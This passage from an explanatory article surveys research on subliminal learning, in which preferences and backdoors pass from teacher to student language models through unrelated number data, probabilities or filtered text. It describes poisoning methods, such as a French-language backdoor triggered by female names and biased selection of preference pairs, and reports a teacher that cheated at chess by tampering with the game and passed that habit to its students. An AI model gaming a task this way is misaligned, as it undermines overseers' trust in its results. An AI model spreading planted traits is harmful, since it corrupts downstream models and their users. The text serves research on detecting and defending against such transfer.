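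$$s = \eta J^{\top} J d.$$

The product of the two changes shows whether they point the same way:

$$d \cdot s = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student does not move against the teacher. It moves partly with the teacher unless *Jd* is zero, which would mean the teacher's change had no effect on its outputs for these inputs. If the teacher acquired its trait by a small step that reduced some error *L*, then *d* = −*α*∇*L* for a positive *α*. The student's step changes *L* by about −(*η*/*α*)‖*Jd*‖², so its error on the trait also falls or stays the same.

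A hypothetical model with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows how the effect of training data can depend on the base model. The model names owls more often as *u* rises, and writes the number 87 more often as *u* + *v* rises. Training it to name owls more often raises *u*, so it also writes 87 more often. Training a student with the same starting weights to write 87 more often raises both *u* and *v*, so the student also names owls more often. In another base model, the frequency of 87 might rise with *v* − *u* instead. Training on the same numbers would then lower *u* and make the student name owls less often. In a third, the frequency of 87 might depend on *v* alone, and training on the numbers would not affect how often the student names owls.

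When the base models differ, the trait is therefore no longer guaranteed to pass, but it still might, because two models may happen to have similar links, especially if they learned from similar text.

Even when the teacher and student start with identical weights, the theorem guarantees little about a full training run. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it covers the student's first step near the shared start, and that later steps may go in other directions. Researchers have studied longer runs in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the set-up, in which the teacher has extra outputs that play no part in recognising digits, and the student learns only to copy those outputs on unrelated images, such as random noise. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports an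 experiment with such extra outputs in which the student classified 55% of digits correctly on average, where guessing would give about 10%. About 78% of the student's training steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The average alignment was only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, so very weak alignment can have a large effect over many steps.

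### Tests across Pythia and OLMo models

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo reported that traits can pass between different base models through numbers after all. They mainly used Pythia, a family of small open models, but also used OLMo, another open family. Some versions of Pythia started from different random weights, and others saw the same training text in a different order, so the researchers could vary the two separately.

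Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer a particular animal, then fine-tuned each student on 10,000 of the teacher's number sequences. Control students trained on numbers that the same base model generated before it acquired the preference. The researchers measured how likely each student was to continue phrases such as "My ideal animal is the" with the teacher's animal.

They tried many combinations of training settings, but few had much effect between different models. An average would have hidden the successes, so they counted the runs in which a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control for the same pair of base models and the same animal. The table gives the share of such runs and, for those runs only, the median rise in probability over the control with the same training settings.

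| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
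| Between Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A rise of 35.3 points could take an animal's probability from 1% to about 36%, while a rise of 0.8 points would take it to 1.8%. The typical effect between different models is smaller than 0.8 points, because that median excludes every run that failed to beat the controls. Chance still does not explain the successes. When starting weights and data order both differed, 5,010 of 26,879 runs beat every control. If the teacher's preference had made no difference, there would have been only about a 5% chance of more than 586 runs doing so.

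The 0.8-point figure pools four animals, and the preference for dogs had a larger effect than the others when it passed between models. For dogs alone, 14% of runs between these Pythia models beat every control, with a median rise of 5.6 points, compared with 96% and 49.0 points when both models were the same. The test between Pythia and OLMo used only dogs, so its 2.5 points should be compared with 5.6, not 0.8. A few combinations had much larger rises than the median, up to 61 points between Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order.

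Sharing starting weights clearly helped transfer in Pythia, but it made no detectable difference in OLMo once the training text differed. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so ordinary distillation might produce less transfer. OLMo students showed hardly any such damage.

### Probabilities and ordinary text

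Using different base models gives much less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary text and adjust their predictions towards the teacher's. They removed text that mentioned the chosen animal. Among Pythia models of the same size, students that shared the teacher's base model picked up its preference no better than others did. In a wider test, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families.

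A teacher that favours bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even where the word doesn't appear in the text, and the student learns from these probabilities. When the researchers removed animal names from the probabilities in a related test, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter version. Transfer through probabilities mainly concerns developers who can run the teacher themselves, since ordinary text files don't include them.

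Ordinary text can also carry a preference to a different model family. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Draganov and others, who instructed a teacher model to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, and asked it to answer everyday requests. They used fixed rules and another model to remove answers that hinted at the preference, but the preference still passed to student models from other families. Later investigators found faint traces of it in the remaining answers, which people and models could often identify by reading the text.

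Another method uses only existing text. From a collection of paired answers, one better and one worse, an attacker keeps the pairs that best match the judgments of a teacher model with a hidden preference. Tang and colleagues report that this method has also passed preferences between model families. A reviewer who reads the pairs one at a time may find nothing wrong, because the bias lies in which pairs were selected.

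Researchers still disagree about whether these effects have the same cause as those in the number experiments. Using a different base model should help a lot if accidental links carry the signal, but if the signal is a faint trace of meaning, any model that understands the language might pick it up.

### Backdoors and harmful habits

In most of these tests, small models pass on harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues tested a more complex behaviour by training a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. They then trained students on about 90,000 number sequences and the teacher's probabilities for each number. The data contained no names and no French. On average, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. The students never answered other prompts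 in French. A student trained on the numbers without the probabilities needed 4.5 million sequences to pick up the behaviour, and its rate peaked at 17%.

In another test, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. After training on numbers and probabilities, its students attempted to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

The teacher and student shared a base model in both experiments, so the results do not show whether a backdoor or a habit of cheating can pass through numbers to a different base model. The only test by Dubiński and colleagues across base models used a harmless skill, counting letters. After training on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, a Qwen student improved from 27% to as much as 60% accuracy. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5% and its control scored 9.3%, even though Nemotron could learn the skill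 from direct examples. This one negative result is weak evidence that backdoors cannot pass between different base models, especially since preferences sometimes do.

### How far the comparison with infection holds

A student model that acquires a backdoor from its teacher is infected, just as an agent with a poisoned configuration file is. A learned preference for owls is not malicious code, even though it also persists between sessions.

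However, training copies a trait less exactly than a computer copies a program. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that in 75% of their evaluations, another trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named cats 39% of the time, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). An attacker who needs an agent to take a precise action at a precise time could not rely on this process.

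A trait also cannot spread by itself like a worm, because somebody has to choose a teacher, collect its output and train a student on it. Thompson's compiler attack, which spread only when people built new software, is a closer comparison. But his code copied itself whole, while the French backdoor kept only about a quarter of its strength. If a second round of training weakened it by the same proportion, about 6% of prompts would still trigger it. This figure is only illustrative, since Dubiński and colleagues tested a single round.

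The danger is greatest when many developers train on the output of one popular teacher model. A single harmful trait could then spread to many agents without any contact between them.

### Control of training data

Using a different base model offers little protection if its developers trained it on the same malicious data. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used worked at every model size they tried, because the documents openly showed the trigger and the response. An owner who wants agents with separate weaknesses therefore has to check where each model's training data came from, as well as its weights.

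Word filters alone are not enough to prevent transfer, as the number experiments show. Shuffling the data is also unreliable. It greatly reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, but Tang and colleagues found that transfer can survive even with lists of random numbers that match the teacher's lists only in how often each number comes first. These lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia, though only 5–36% in OLMo.

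A developer also cannot count on a particular training method to prevent a preference from passing between models. Feng and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added ones. After training on about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, the student named cats 3% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and 87% of the time with the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation. With 500,000 sequences, ordinary fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Data that seemed harmless in one training run can therefore change a model in another.

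Testing the teacher or one student only partly shows how a trait can spread between models. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences for an animal could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on where the teachers' own training documents mentioned the animal. A model's ability to pass on a trait also develops separately from its ability to acquire one. An early version of Pythia acquired almost nothing from later versions but could still influence them.

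A developer can inspect the dataset itself. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the written instruction that would make a model most likely to produce the data. On number sequences from animal-loving teachers, their method recovered an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while the best competing method did so in seven. It sometimes found the trait even when a student trained on the same data had not acquired it. It was less reliable when the researchers gave the teacher its trait by altering its internal state instead of instructing it. It might also miss traits that no short instruction can describe. For example, Dubiński and colleagues could not find a prompt that reproduced the letter-counting skill they studied.

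Amjith and colleagues instead translated the changes in the student's weights into words, and identified the trait of nearly every student they tested. These were again simple traits such as animals, colours and art styles, so the result does not show that the method would find a backdoor.

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by generating their own training data and recording which model wrote each part, which base model it came from and what instructions it had. If someone later finds a backdoor in a teacher, they can exclude its output and retrain the student from a copy saved before it was trained on that output. Text from the web rarely comes with such a record, so developers who rely on it may not know which models have influenced the student.
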